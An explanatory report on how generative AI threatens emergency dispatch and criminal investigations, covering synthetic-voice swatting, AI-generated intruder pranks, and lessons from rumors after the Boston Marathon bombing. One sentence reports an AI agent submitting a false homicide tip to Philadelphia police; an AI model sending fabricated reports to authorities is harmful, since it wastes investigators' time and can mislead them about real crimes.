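# How generative AI could disrupt emergency response and active criminal investigations

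## How responders and investigators depend on information from the public

Emergency services and criminal investigators rely largely on what other people tell them. Dispatchers and detectives seldom witness the events themselves, so they act on reports from people who did, or who claim they did. People in the United States made 215.2 million calls to 911, the national emergency number, in 2024, according to the County Commissioners Association of Pennsylvania's *911 Calls* (2026). The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was receiving about 4,300 calls and electronic tips a day.

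Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures, sound or video on request. It matters to responders and investigators because it makes false accounts of events easy to produce. Synthetic media is images, video, audio or text that such software has produced or substantially altered. Crisis informatics, the study of how people and organizations use information technology during disasters and other emergencies, is older than these tools. *Engage and Mobilize!* (Purohit, Buntain and colleagues, 2025) traces the field to work from 2007 that did not yet mention social media.

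The public reports information mainly through emergency calls, social media posts, answers to police appeals, and tips. These routes differ in who decides what to do with a report, how long that person has to decide, and how well they can check it.

### An emergency call

When a caller reports a man with a gun in a house, the telephone network routes the call to an answering point, where a call-taker asks for the address, a callback number, what is happening and what the people involved look like. This is triage, or sorting incoming calls or tips by urgency and credibility before anyone acts on them. In Mesa, Arizona, the call-taker gives the call a priority, from "E" for a threat to life down to "5" for a routine report, and sends the details to a dispatcher while still asking questions. The City of Mesa's *How Does 911 Work?* explains that the dispatcher confirms the priority. Both people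 assess the call without going to the scene.

Emergency call centers judge information from the public quickly. The National Emergency Number Association (NENA), which writes standards for American call centers, requires them to answer 90 percent of calls within 15 seconds. King County's *911 Call Statistics* reports that the eleven centers in and around Seattle were well above that in the year to September 2026. Working out what the caller needs takes longer. NFPA Journal (2023), a fire-safety magazine, reported that this took an average of 1 minute 18 seconds in centers that followed the fire service's standard and nearly 7 minutes in centers that followed none.

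911 call-takers have few ways to check what a caller tells them. In October 2026, 87.59 percent of North Carolina's 911 calls came from mobile phones, according to the North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *Year-Over-Year Comparisons*. NCT911's *How Does Location Work for 911?* says that call-takers often have to ask mobile callers for their exact location. A phone without active service gives the center no location and no way to call back. The National 911 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) says that hoaxers often use such phones, and that the center must still find out whether an emergency exists.

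Other callers are often the best evidence that a report is true. A real mass shooting normally prompts many calls, so the FBI lists a lone call among the signs of a hoax. But a report of a gunman inside a private house may well be the only call, whether or not it is true. For such cases *Swatting*, guidance from APCO International, an association of public-safety communications staff, repeats what it calls the number one rule: "When in doubt, send them out." The rule is sensible, since a wasted trip usually does far less harm than an ignored shooting. But it also means that a hoax caller can get responders sent just by leaving the call-taker in doubt.

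Newer 911 networks also let the public send text, pictures and video, whereas older ones carry little besides voice, according to NENA's *The Next Generation 9-1-1 Guide for 9-1-1 Authorities* (2020). In 2018, when making a convincing fake took real skill, Chuck Wexler, who heads the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing research group, told Connecticut Public that somebody could send a fabricated video to a dispatch center.

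### A post that monitoring staff see

If a resident posts a video of a flooded street without calling anyone, someone in an emergency management agency has to find the video, work out where it was filmed, decide whether to believe it, and pass it to the people who send rescue boats.

Purohit and colleagues surveyed 153 practitioners in the United States and Europe in 2022 and interviewed 11 people in depth. Over three-quarters said their agencies used social media daily or weekly. Far fewer monitored it continuously, and more than 60 percent of the answers about job roles described people doing several jobs at once. Asked for the most critical barrier to using social media in an emergency operations center, 36 percent chose a lack of staff or management support, and 29 percent chose unverified information or sources. These barriers are connected because verification requires staff. Volunteers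 make up for part of the staff shortage. The European Emergency Number Association points to Virtual Operations Support Teams, groups of volunteers who help emergency agencies online.

Location is the hardest detail to get. One interviewee wrote back to people to ask where they were and found that many did not want to tell the government. Several interviewees found pictures and video particularly useful, and one explained that a video lets staff see how deep floodwater is and whether it is getting into houses. The survey closed in September 2022, when few members of the public could have faked such a video.

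### A public appeal for a suspect's identity

In an appeal, the police contact the public first. For example, a shop camera may have recorded a robber whose face no officer recognizes. The lead investigator, typically with the press office, decides whether to publish the picture. They have time to consider the decision unless the suspect seems likely to hurt someone else soon.

After police publish a picture of someone they want to identify, members of the public send in names, and detectives check each one against records, movements and physical evidence. This can work very well. 10News' *FBI reports an uptick in tips following high-profile incidents* credits information from the public with making a difference after the attack on the US Capitol and the mass shooting at a Buffalo grocery store. But these checks only keep errors out of the detectives' own conclusions. Anyone can copy the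 picture, alter it and attach a name to it in front of a large audience, long before an investigator has looked into that name.

### A tip by phone or web form

A tip usually names a person or describes a plan, and may concern something that has not happened yet. Threat intake examiners at the FBI's National Threat Operations Center in West Virginia take the calls and read the online forms. Their caseload ranges from bank robbery and public corruption to terrorism, according to HSToday.

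Software now helps sort tips from the public. FBI Director Kash Patel wrote in May 2026 that AI tools transcribe each call, draft a summary and compare it with other open threats. He wrote that every tip also receives a "lead value" to direct examiners to the most threatening ones. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) also reports his claim that this triage helped stop a school massacre in North Carolina. Examiners still evaluate the tips, but the score affects which ones they see first. A system that looks for signs of danger will presumably also rank a well-written false threat highly.

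Detectives working on an old case have more time than a dispatcher. They can compare a tip with the case file, look for facts that only a witness would know, and contact any sender who left a name. But each check takes investigators' time, and a tip sent through an anonymous form gives them little to start from.

### What the tools produce, and why price matters

Current image generators can produce photographs of events that never happened. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the models available in October 2026. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference pictures and can keep five people looking the same across images. Some models search the web before generating an image, so a picture of an invented accident can include a real street sign. Users can correct visible mistakes by typing requests. Several images that agree with each other may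 all come from the same few reference pictures, which is a problem for anyone who checks images by comparing them.

Video generators do the same for moving scenes. Wu and colleagues' review includes a case in which Chinese authorities detained the publisher of a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post labeled the video as AI-generated. Voice-cloning software imitates a particular person's voice from recordings of their speech. Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that hoax callers increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects in calls to law enforcement. Language models can write a witness statement in any tone, or fifty statements with no phrases in common.

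An AI agent is a system that takes actions by itself, such as browsing websites and submitting forms. Agents no longer need a large or expensive model. Over a year ago, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) described a small, fast model as particularly effective at operating a computer.

In emergency work, realism matters until the material can pass a hurried first look. Beyond that point, price and speed probably add more to the danger. A call-taker with a minute to decide hears a voice over a phone line, so a fake voice doesn't need to be studio quality. Wu and colleagues argue that even a visibly flawed image can cause a serious error if its recipient trusts the apparent sender. A low price lets someone make many versions and keep the best, or send them all, and speed lets a false picture arrive while the event is still going on and nobody has yet established the facts. Making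 another version takes seconds of machine time, while checking it takes minutes of a trained person's time, and the time needed for checking has not fallen nearly as far. None of this measures how often people misuse the tools, as the same review points out, because prices show only what people can afford to do.

### Three harms

A false lead is information that sends responders or investigators after something that did not happen or is somewhere else. In November 2025, a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, called 911 after a caller using her mother's phone number said someone was threatening her mother with a gun. She had also heard a voice in the background that sounded like her mother's. Officers tracked the mother's phone to her workplace, saw it start to move and pulled over a car, according to Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025). The call was an AI scam, and there was no hostage.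 Tracking the phone did not expose the scam because the phone's ordinary movement happened to fit the story.

Misidentification means naming or depicting the wrong person as a suspect. This happened in Minneapolis in January 2026, when people online used AI to generate a face for a masked federal agent and attached an unrelated person's name to it.

Overload occurs when reports arrive faster than staff can assess them, so that genuine ones wait or are missed. It can happen without AI. The Los Angeles Police Department received 2,948,076 emergency calls in 2024 and answered 2,400,789, leaving nearly 19 percent unanswered. Some of those callers probably hung up and called again, so the gap is not a count of missed emergencies, but it does show that a large center may have little spare capacity even without synthetic calls.

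Small increases in calls do surprising damage to a center like that, because waiting times rise faster than the number of calls. The LAPD planned its staffing for an average of 332 emergency calls an hour with an Erlang calculator, a standard tool of telephone engineering. To illustrate with the same kind of formula, suppose each call takes three minutes and 22 call-takers are on duty (both numbers are invented). The calls then amount to 332 × 3 ÷ 60 = 16.6 call-takers' worth of continuous work, which 22 people could handle if calls arrived evenly. Calls actually arrive in bunches, and the formula accounts for that.

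| Calls per hour (illustrative) | Callers who wait over 15 seconds |
|---|---|
| 332 | about 10% |
| 365 (10% more) | about 23% |
| 398 (20% more) | about 47% |

The calculation is a rough guide at best, because it assumes that calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up. Under those assumptions, a 10% increase in calls more than doubles the share of callers who wait too long, including people with real emergencies.

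### Three sources of false reports

Some people deliberately give responders false information. Swatting, for example, is a hoax emergency call meant to send armed police to someone else's address. *Managing Swatting in Your Center* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists intimidation, harassment and drawing police away before a larger event among the aims of swatting.

Others want amusement or attention. According to CISA, swatting began as a prank among video gamers. In 2025, the British Columbia Wildfire Service warned residents about viral AI-generated pictures of wildfires, which some viewers had believed were real. Nobody has established why people made them. In *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies*, York University professors Ali Asgary and Maleknaz Nayebi list enjoyment, prestige and money among the usual motives for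 such material. Someone who posts a fake fire for views may not consider that a crew could be sent to look for it.

The third source is people who mean no harm and software that was given no malicious instructions. The people include the frightened daughter in Lawrence and anyone who "sharpens" a blurred photograph hoping to help the police. The software includes an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, which ended up in a spam filter, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

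The distinction matters because a remedy that works on one source can fail on another. The threat of prison may deter a swatter, but it can't prevent an honest mistake. Training call-takers to detect lies wouldn't help with honest mistakes either. The woman in Lawrence was not lying, and a call-taker listening for deceit would have heard real fear and been more inclined to believe her.

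## What earlier disasters and manhunts showed about rumors

People spread false reports in emergencies, often with good intentions, long before generative AI existed. A rumor is a claim that circulates before anyone has confirmed it, and it may turn out to be true. In the early 2010s, Twitter (now X) let researchers collect millions of public posts while an event was still going on, and specialists in crisis informatics used them to follow rumors almost minute by minute. Their results provide a baseline for judging claims about AI's effect. If a mislabeled photograph spread faster than its correction in 2013, an AI-generated picture doing the same today does not show that AI has made matters worse.

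Much of this work concerns the Boston Marathon bombing. Two bombs exploded near the finish line at 2:49 p.m. on Monday, April 15, 2013, killing three people and injuring 264. The FBI published pictures of two suspects on Thursday afternoon and named them early Friday as the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Tamerlan had died during the night in a shootout with police, who arrested Dzhokhar on Friday evening.

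### Three false rumors

For *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (2014), Starbird, Maddock and colleagues collected about 10.6 million public tweets from 4.7 million accounts over the six days after the Boston Marathon bombing. Each tweet contained "boston," "bomb," "explosion," "marathon" or "blast," and more than half were retweets, or forwarded copies of other users' posts. The researchers mapped the 100 most common hashtags, noticed several rumors, and chose three that later proved false. For each rumor, they searched for telltale words, such as "girl" and "running," read every distinct tweet, and labeled it and all its copies as misinformation, a correction or neither.

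The biggest of the three rumors grew out of a true report. At about 6:30 p.m. on the day of the bombing, NBC News announced that an eight-year-old spectator had died. The child was a boy, but about 45 minutes later a Twitter user wrote that an eight-year-old girl had died while running the marathon. Within minutes, someone else added a photograph of a girl in a race. Starbird and colleagues judged that the person who added the photograph knew the story was false.

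Another rumor blamed the US government. Users of the discussion sites Reddit and 4chan searched photographs of the crowd for backpacks like the exploded ones in the FBI's pictures. They found two men with dark backpacks and matching clothes, and some users thought an emblem on one man's hat showed that the pair were Navy SEALs. In later versions of the rumor, the men were private security contractors. The third rumor was that Sunil Tripathi, a missing student, was one of the bombers.

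| False rumor | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it | False tweets per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 |
| Navy SEALs or contractors did it | 3,793 | 212 | 18 |
| Sunil Tripathi was a bomber | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 |

People corrected all three rumors, but Starbird and colleagues called the corrections "muted." Corrections tended to rise and fall with the false posts, but later and at a far lower volume. The story of the girl kept circulating at a low level after people had stopped correcting it.

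These ratios are probably somewhat too high. The collection missed replies such as "that's fake" if they didn't contain one of the five search words. The researchers also picked rumors that were prominent enough to notice, which would have left out any that other users quashed in ten minutes. Still, the collection would have to have missed nearly 89,000 corrections of the girl rumor for them to equal the posts spreading it, so the finding that corrections were far outnumbered looks sound. The exact ratios are less certain, and none of them measures how many people believed the rumors.

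### How Sunil Tripathi became a suspect

Tripathi was a 22-year-old Brown University student who had gone missing on March 16. His family had set up a Facebook page in the hope that he would see it and call home. He had died a month before the bombing, but nobody knew that until April 23.

Within hours of the Boston Marathon bombing, the FBI asked bystanders for pictures and video. *Run Amok* (Tapia, LaLone and Kim, 2014) describes two online groups that gathered pictures and video and shared them with the FBI and among themselves. The amateurs did not yet know what the suspects looked like, so they looked for people with backpacks. That Thursday, the New York Post ran a front-page photograph of two young men under the headline "Bag Men." Neither was a suspect, and one was a high school student, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boston bombings* (2013).

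KPBS's *Social Media's Rush To Judgment In The Boston Bombings* (2013) reported that the FBI published its own pictures shortly after 5 p.m. that day, partly to curb such rumors. At first this made things worse, because it gave the amateurs faces to match. At about 7:40 p.m. one of Tripathi's former classmates tweeted that he looked like the second suspect, and a Reddit thread took up the comparison. Another user also saw a likeness but said the FBI's pictures were too grainy to be sure. The Los Angeles Times described amateurs using drawings and circles to illustrate their matches.

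The family began to receive abuse that evening. Mother Jones' *My Innocent Brother Was Made Into a Bombing Suspect* reports that they took the Facebook page down around 10 p.m. and contacted the FBI. One Twitter user found even the page's disappearance suspicious, calling it "weird." The theory had not yet spread widely. Until 2 a.m., people posted one to three tweets a minute linking Tripathi to the bombing, and most were guesses.

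Overnight the real suspects killed a police officer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and fought with police in nearby Watertown. Members of the public listened to police radio on scanners, and some Reddit users typed up what they heard. At some point an officer spelled out a surname: "M as in Mike, Mulugeta." CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) explains that this had nothing to do with the bombing. But at 2:43 a.m., a minute after praising people for being right rather than first, a Twitter user announced that the Boston police had identified two suspects, "Mike Mulugeta" and Sunil Tripathi. The name "Mike" came from the officer's spelling of Mulugeta. Several groups have since gone through the recordings and found no mention of Tripathi, according to International Business Times' *The Sunil Tripathi Saga Is Not A Lesson About Police Scanners*.

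Seven minutes later, a cameraman for a television station in Hartford, Connecticut, repeated both names and credited the police scanner. Other journalists passed the names on. Between 2:40 and 3:00 a.m., false tweets about Tripathi rose from 40 in one ten-minute period to 4,690 in the next.

The mention of the scanner made the rumor more believable, and Talking Points Memo's *Coda* recalls that a "cockamamie theory" suddenly looked proven. The man who posted the names had been following the Tripathi rumor, so his "police" identification was most likely the Reddit theory repeated and attributed to police. To anyone who saw both, they looked like two separate sources that agreed.

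Reporters from the Associated Press, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters then tried to reach the family. Tripathi's sister received 58 calls in just over an hour, and her mother kept wanting to answer in case it was Sunil. CJR quotes a voicemail to the sister in which a Talking Points Memo reporter stated as fact that the scanner had identified her brother as a potential suspect. The authorities did not name the Tsarnaev brothers as the suspects until about 6:45 a.m. The following Monday, Reddit apologized for "online witch hunts." BuzzFeed News' *Reddit Apologizes For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"* reported that Reddit had already shut the forum devoted to finding the bombers, and that the forum's creator called it a mistake.

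Commentators disagreed about the lesson. Woodward (2013) blamed journalists for repeating scanner traffic without confirming it. International Business Times replied that it had taken the name from Twitter and never heard it on a scanner. This is correct, but Woodward's rule still largely holds, because a reporter who had tried to confirm the name, even just by replaying the recording, would not have found it there. Some of what the amateurs typed up was useful. A freelance photographer told CJR that Reddit's scanner notes had led him to an FBI search and a National Guard staging area, which he could then go and see for himself. He could not check a name that way, and he advised Reddit users not to post any.

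Alexis Madrigal, who covered the episode for The Atlantic, told KPBS that it disrupted the official inquiry because investigators had to deal with a stream of false suspects. That is plausible, but it is a journalist's judgment rather than a measure of hours lost, so the extent of the disruption is unclear.

### Why some rumors burned out and others lasted

*Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* (Maddock, Starbird and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the same tweets with finer labels, distinguishing flat assertions, speculation, hedged posts ("probable, but not confirmed") and questions. It also added a fourth rumor, in which a man who had planned to propose to his girlfriend after the race found her dead.

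This story and the one about the girl both began as claims without a photograph, and each spread widely, or surged again, once somebody added one. The proposal story used a real Boston Globe photograph, whose caption described a man comforting an injured woman. The rumor about the girl reached almost 2,300 tweets in ten minutes at 9:50 p.m. on the day of the bombing, while corrections never exceeded 56 in ten minutes. By 10:45 the next morning, 90 percent of the tweets about it had been posted, so an official who spent the morning preparing a careful denial would have published it after most of the sharing was over.

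The Navy SEAL rumor stayed small, peaking at 163 tweets an hour on April 17. About 61 percent of the tweets were speculation. But people were still posting 20 to 70 tweets an hour about it when the data ended, well after the arrest of the actual bomber. Links to outside material kept reviving it, especially links to InfoWars, a conspiracy website, and to a YouTube video. Believers could treat the arrest as part of the plot, so no announcement would have settled the matter for them.

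The Tripathi rumor spread slowly for hours, surged and then dropped off sharply. It is the only one of the four in which corrections eventually outnumbered false posts. Maddock and colleagues suggest that these patterns represent different types of rumor, roughly a meme, a conspiracy theory and a collective attempt to work something out. Because they studied only four rumors from one event, they rightly call for more cases before anyone relies on the types.

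They also found that people spreading the girl rumor mostly copied it, while people correcting it more often wrote something of their own. This difference matters more now than it did then. Retweets made up 97.6 percent of the tweets asserting the rumor and 48.2 percent of the corrections. Even among distinct tweets, a random hundred asserting the rumor contained an average of 260 different words, compared with 414 for a hundred corrections.

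In *Centralized, Parallel, and Distributed Information Processing during Collective Sensemaking*, Krafft, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied how versions of the story of the girl were related, to find out why it survived even though people had pointed out so early that it was false. Collective sensemaking means people working out together what is going on. A denial in one conversation should reach the others if people pool what they know, but it may not if they talk in separate streams.

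The researchers tagged 4,826 distinct tweets for six details, including whether the child was a boy, was a spectator, or was running for the victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting. They counted each combination of details as one version and found 27. They then asked how each new version could have arisen. If some earlier tweets contain "young girl, running for Sandy Hook" and others contain "it was a boy," a tweet with all of these details must have drawn on both, so it counts as a merger. A tweet that adds a new detail to an old version, or drops one, needs only one earlier version as its source. Some cases were ambiguous, so the researchers counted them twice, once to minimize the number of mergers and once to maximize it.

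Between 10 and 17 of the 27 versions combined earlier ones, but people rarely shared the merged versions. About 96 or 97 percent of the tweets, including retweets, belonged to versions that drew on one earlier version or none. People posted denials almost immediately, but the main versions kept circulating alongside them. Combining information did not guarantee accuracy. One person who merged versions concluded that a girl and a boy had both died, and that both had been running in honor of Sandy Hook.

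Krafft and colleagues are cautious about generalizing from this finding. Their method assumes that no two people think of the same detail independently, which is surely false in some cases, and they analyzed only one rumor, which somebody probably started on purpose. Still, the finding fits the other Boston evidence. A correction can be accurate, prompt and public without ever reaching the people who are sharing the story.

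### Who did the spreading

Six months before Boston, Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York and New Jersey, and Twitter users shared fake pictures of sharks swimming in the streets. Gupta, Lamba and colleagues (2013), in *Faking Sandy*, found 10,350 tweets containing fake images of the storm. About 86 percent were retweets. The top 30 users, out of more than 10,000, accounted for 90 percent of the retweets, and only about 11 percent of the spread passed from users to their followers. People evidently found the pictures in other ways, such as by searching for storm news.

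This is encouraging because an emergency agency can watch 30 accounts but not 10,000. However, researchers identified those accounts only afterwards. Gupta and colleagues also trained software to separate tweets with fake pictures from tweets with real ones, and it was right 97 percent of the time. But when most of the examples are copies of each other, software can score well by recognizing tweets it has effectively already seen. A high score on tweets about Sandy is therefore weak evidence that the software would recognize a new fake in the next storm.

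Some of the same researchers examined nearly 8 million tweets about the Boston bombing. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Wake of the Boston Marathon Bombing* (2013) reported that, among the most widely shared content, they found 29 percent was rumors and fake content, about half was opinion, and 20 percent was accurate information. The 29 percent figure doesn't apply to everything on Twitter about the bombing, because the most widely shared content would include the falsehoods that spread successfully.

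They also found that many of the users who spread the false content had large followings or verified accounts, so an established account was a poor guide to accuracy. They identified more than 6,000 accounts that people created during the event and Twitter later suspended. Twitter may have suspended some of them for reasons other than spreading these rumors, but opportunists were quick to set up accounts around a disaster even when they had to do most of the writing themselves.

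### Why people pass rumors on

Missing information explains much of why these rumors spread. News reports had given the dead child's age but not a name or sex, and a Twitter user supplied the rest. The FBI published the suspects' faces about thirteen and a half hours before their names, and the Tripathi rumor circulated almost entirely in that interval. During those hours, people could find only guesses about who the suspects were, though the FBI can hardly be blamed for not announcing names it had not yet established.

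Fear also gives people reasons to spread rumors. Maddock and colleagues draw on older work in social psychology, which holds that rumors help people make sense of a threat and manage the risk, and that sharing news after a shocking event can itself bring relief. One version of the girl rumor asked readers to retweet "for respect." People who forwarded it probably meant it more as a tribute than as a factual report, and they may not have thought to check it.

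Starbird and colleagues cite an earlier finding that half of all retweets occur within an hour of the original post, so someone who spends an hour checking a post has typically missed half of the retweets. Each time a post is forwarded, it also tends to get separated from its author, time and context, which makes it harder for the next person to check.

Many people want to help in an emergency. LaLone, Toups and Tapia (2020), in *The Structure of Citizen Bystander Offering Behaviors*, studied 4,226 tweets with the hashtag #BostonHelp. The first, an offer of water and a place to stay, appeared 89 minutes after the Boston Marathon explosions. Others offered spare beds, food and phone charging, and local news sites gathered the offers into shared lists. The researchers could not establish how many stranded runners accepted, but the offers seem to have been more than idle excitement. They came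 from the same kind of public that was searching photographs for the bombers, and a general appeal to stay offline during an emergency would discourage the offers of help as well as the amateur searches.

People can act on any of these motives without software. Soroush Vosoughi, a student who followed the manhunt on social media from a locked-down dormitory, later studied true and false news on Twitter. Digital Trends' *Fake news spreads faster than truth, but bots aren't to blame* reports that automated accounts did not explain why the false news traveled faster.

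### Does the crowd correct itself?

There had been good reason to hope that Twitter users would correct false rumors. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, Marcelo Mendoza and colleagues found that users questioned false rumors more often than true ones. False rumors drew roughly one denial for every tweet that affirmed them. The researchers suggested that software could use such denials to spot misinformation. Others went further and treated the denials as enough to correct the rumors. After social media users falsely identified Sunil Tripathi as a Boston Marathon bombing suspect, The Dish (2013), a political blog, kept its record of that night's tweets online as an example of how Twitter "quickly self-corrects in real-time." But the false identification had gone largely unchallenged for hours while reporters called his family.

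The Boston studies support the modest version of the idea. Someone always objected, often for good reasons. One user pointed out that runners had to be at least 18, so an eight-year-old could not have been in the race. At 3:20 a.m. on the Friday, another correctly wrote that the scanner had not named Tripathi. Searching for posts like these would have helped an analyst find doubtful claims.

These cases do not support the idea that such objections stop a rumor. Even in the Tripathi case, the best example in its favor, the correction depended heavily on newsrooms and the authorities. Corrections first equaled false posts at 5:21 a.m., as people quoted an NBC statement that he was not a suspect. They outnumbered false posts at 6:48, as people shared an Associated Press report naming the real suspect. In their earlier analysis, Starbird and colleagues thought that corrections had begun to outnumber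 false posts before the official announcement, and they may have been right, since the data has gaps. But by then the crowd was mostly sharing a correction from a source with better access to the facts.

CNN, Fox News and the Associated Press wrongly reported an arrest two days before the real one, according to Tadias Magazine (2013). People who share whatever the news media confirm will also spread such errors.

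Hedging also helped less than one might expect, because it does much less for the person named in a post than for the person who posts it. Maddock and colleagues counted 1,222 hedged tweets about Tripathi. One journalist reminded his followers that scanner reports are always unconfirmed, but repeated the claim about "the missing Brown student" in the same tweet.

### What should still hold, and what may not

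The findings about how people behave should still apply, because they never depended much on how Twitter worked. People still want a suspect's name before the police have one. Since late 2023, for example, social media users have repeatedly blamed mass shootings on "Sahil Omar," a man who does not exist. Two false reports from the same source will still seem to confirm each other. Officials will still have to publish early to reach people while they are sharing rumors, since nothing suggests that rumors now spread more slowly.

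The ratio of false posts to corrections in Boston is a poor basis for predicting the next emergency, because it varied from 5 to 44 within one week. The platform has also changed. In 2013, Twitter showed people the newest posts from accounts they followed, while X now selects and ranks posts by default, which could show a correction to more people or to fewer. It is now harder for researchers to measure the effect, because X has ended the free access to data that made the Boston studies possible.

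Generative AI threatens some of the methods for detecting rumors more directly. In 2013 a researcher could find most posts about the girl rumor by searching for two words, because the people spreading it copied one another. Varied wording suggested a real discussion among many people. With a language model, one person could spread a rumor in wording just as varied.

Generative AI could also remove the clues that exposed the false pictures. Hoaxers in 2013 generally had to use real photographs, which might not fit their stories. A skeptical Twitter user noticed that the girl in the picture was wearing a race tag marked "5k," and the photograph of the grieving boyfriend had its original caption in the Boston Globe. A generated picture has no original caption to find, and its maker can ask for the right race tag. People could show that Tripathi had not been named on the scanner because they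 could replay the recording. Today somebody could post a synthetic clip of an officer reading out his name, and listeners would need a complete recording from a source they trusted to show that no officer had said it.

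## Deciding whether to send crews: synthetic calls and false scenes

A dispatcher can't wait to see whether a rumor turns out to be false. Generative AI can distort the decision to send officers by faking a caller's voice, or by producing a fake picture that either frightens an honest person into calling or reaches the agency directly.

### Hoax calls in synthetic voices

Swatters had been using computer-made voices for several years when Diaz described their growing use for NPR in November 2026. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox reported that an account called Torswats, on the messaging service Telegram, was selling hoax emergency calls spoken in a synthetic voice. *Incident 524* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, lists schools and homes among the targets. Cox thought the synthetic voice let the seller make many calls with little effort and without revealing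 their own voice. In one case authorities charged a 16-year-old boy who had allegedly ordered the threats. Experts quoted in The Star's *US 'swatting' pranks stoke alarm in election year* (2024) named text-to-voice programs among the tools that helped swatters.

It is hard to say how common synthetic voices have become in swatting calls. According to The Week's *Hoax callers menace thousands of people a year*, some swatters use synthesized voices and effects, but the thousands in the headline are the victims of all swatting. The FBI updated its public warning about swatting in August 2026 and did not mention synthetic voices. That is only weak evidence that they are rare, because the warning is mainly for schools, households and other likely targets, who would do the same things whether or not the voice was synthetic. Synthetic calls would also be difficult to count. A call-taker who is fooled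 has no reason to record the voice as synthetic, while a suspicious one may mistake a bad line or an unusual accent for AI.

Hoaxers could already reach many places without generative AI. NPR (2022) found that calls from a single internet phone number had reached 125 places in 19 states, sometimes with only four seconds between calls. Schools, police, fire departments and emergency dispatchers made up 92 percent of the places. Synthetic voices therefore probably help hoaxers more with disguise and acting than with making more calls. This could change if software held many convincing conversations at once, since a person can hold only one.

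### What a call-taker can check

The FBI's warning lists signs of a hoax call, and synthetic speech weakens some of them more than others. A caller may sound too calm for the events described, seem to read from a script, or mispronounce a local street. These signs depend on the hoaxer's performance, and a good voice generator with recorded screams in the background could remove most of them. A better voice doesn't by itself remove the signs that depend on the telephone network or the supposed scene. The call may come from abroad, or arrive on a non-emergency line because the caller's internet phone service cannot dial 911. The caller may be unable to give a full name or a location, or may change an answer when the call-taker repeats the question.

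Calling back is the simplest test. If the hoaxer has disguised the number, the call-taker may reach its real owner, who will know nothing about a shooting. An unanswered callback is much weaker evidence of a hoax, because someone hiding from a gunman may have silenced the phone, and some phones that can reach 911 cannot receive calls.

Location data can also help, when the center has any. A report is more believable if the phone is at the reported address. If the phone is somewhere else, the call-taker should ask why, but that doesn't prove the report false, since people often call about a relative in another town. The daughter in Lawrence, Kansas, who believed that a gunman was holding her mother, made an honest call of this kind.

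A second source is usually the best check. A lone call is most suspicious when it concerns somewhere like a school at noon, where hundreds of people have phones, and the call-taker can also ring the school office. Other dispatch centers can help too. On April 5, 2022, calls from the number NPR examined went only to North Carolina and Ohio. If an Ohio center had learned that neighboring centers had just received the same story, it would have had a much better reason for doubt than the caller's tone.

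Most of these checks can be done while officers are driving to the scene. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine that now lists synthetic voices and manipulated pictures of incidents as a threat to 911 centers, similarly advises that when a call raises concerns, the safest course is often to dispatch, tell the crews what is uncertain, and alert a supervisor. Software that estimates whether a voice is synthetic might eventually help, but it would not show whether anyone is in danger, which is what the dispatcher needs to know.

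### Honest calls about invented intruders

In October 2025, police in several countries began to receive calls prompted by what social media users called the "AI homeless man prank." People, many of them teenagers, used AI image generators to add a disheveled stranger to a picture of their own home, then sent it to a parent or partner, who sometimes called the police.

BBC's *Police issue warning over AI homeless man prank* describes a call to Dorset Police, in England, from an "extremely concerned parent" who believed a man was in the house with their daughter. In Fountain, Colorado, a mother called 911 after her daughter sent her an AI-generated picture of an intruder. KRDO's *Police warn against viral AI intruder prank* (2025) reports a massive police response. Officers were about to force their way in when the daughter admitted the prank, according to KOAA's *Fountain Police Department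 warns parents of new social media prank*. Police in Round Rock, Texas, responded to two similar calls, Police1 reports.

In Maryland, a woman sent her husband a picture of an intruder lying on their couch. Eight police cruisers raced to the house, TechSpot reports. The husband also raced there in an unmarked civilian car, running through intersections, according to court documents described by The Banner. He may have been in the most danger of anyone involved. Officers found his wife unharmed, with a phone on a tripod beside her, and police told colleagues still on their way that they could slow down.

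Like the daughter in Lawrence, these callers were honest and frightened, so their calls would have shown none of the usual signs of a hoax. They could give their names, describe the house and answer the same question twice.

The child who knew the picture was fake was at home with a phone. Dorset Police asked people who receive such pictures to try to check that they aren't a prank before dialing 999, the British emergency number. A quick call to the child is sensible, but if the child doesn't answer, the parent shouldn't keep trying before calling for help. A ringing phone could also give away somebody who really is hiding. It seems safer for the call-taker to send officers and then ask the parent to try the child from another phone. That way, the child can admit to a prank while the officers are on the road, and no time is lost if there is an intruder.

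The number of news reports is a poor guide to the number of calls. An entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings*, lists dozens of articles from a single week, many of which retell the Dorset call. Another OECD entry, *AI-Generated Prank Images Cause Police Response and Public Resource Waste in China* (2025), records police responses in that country. Staffordshire Police noted an increase in calls, including some about fake workmen, but gave no figure. NBC News' *'AI homeless man prank' on social media prompts concern from local authorities* adds a sheriff's department that reported two incidents and said both juveniles involved faced criminal charges. Together with the cases in Dorset, Fountain, Round Rock and Maryland, that makes seven separate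 incidents. The true total is surely higher, but these reports don't show that the prank ever overwhelmed an emergency service. They do show armed officers hurrying toward a family's home with a false picture of who was inside. Najib's *Police departments issue warnings on AI 'homeless man' prank* (2025) reports that police in Yonkers, New York, made the same point about officers responding with lights and sirens.

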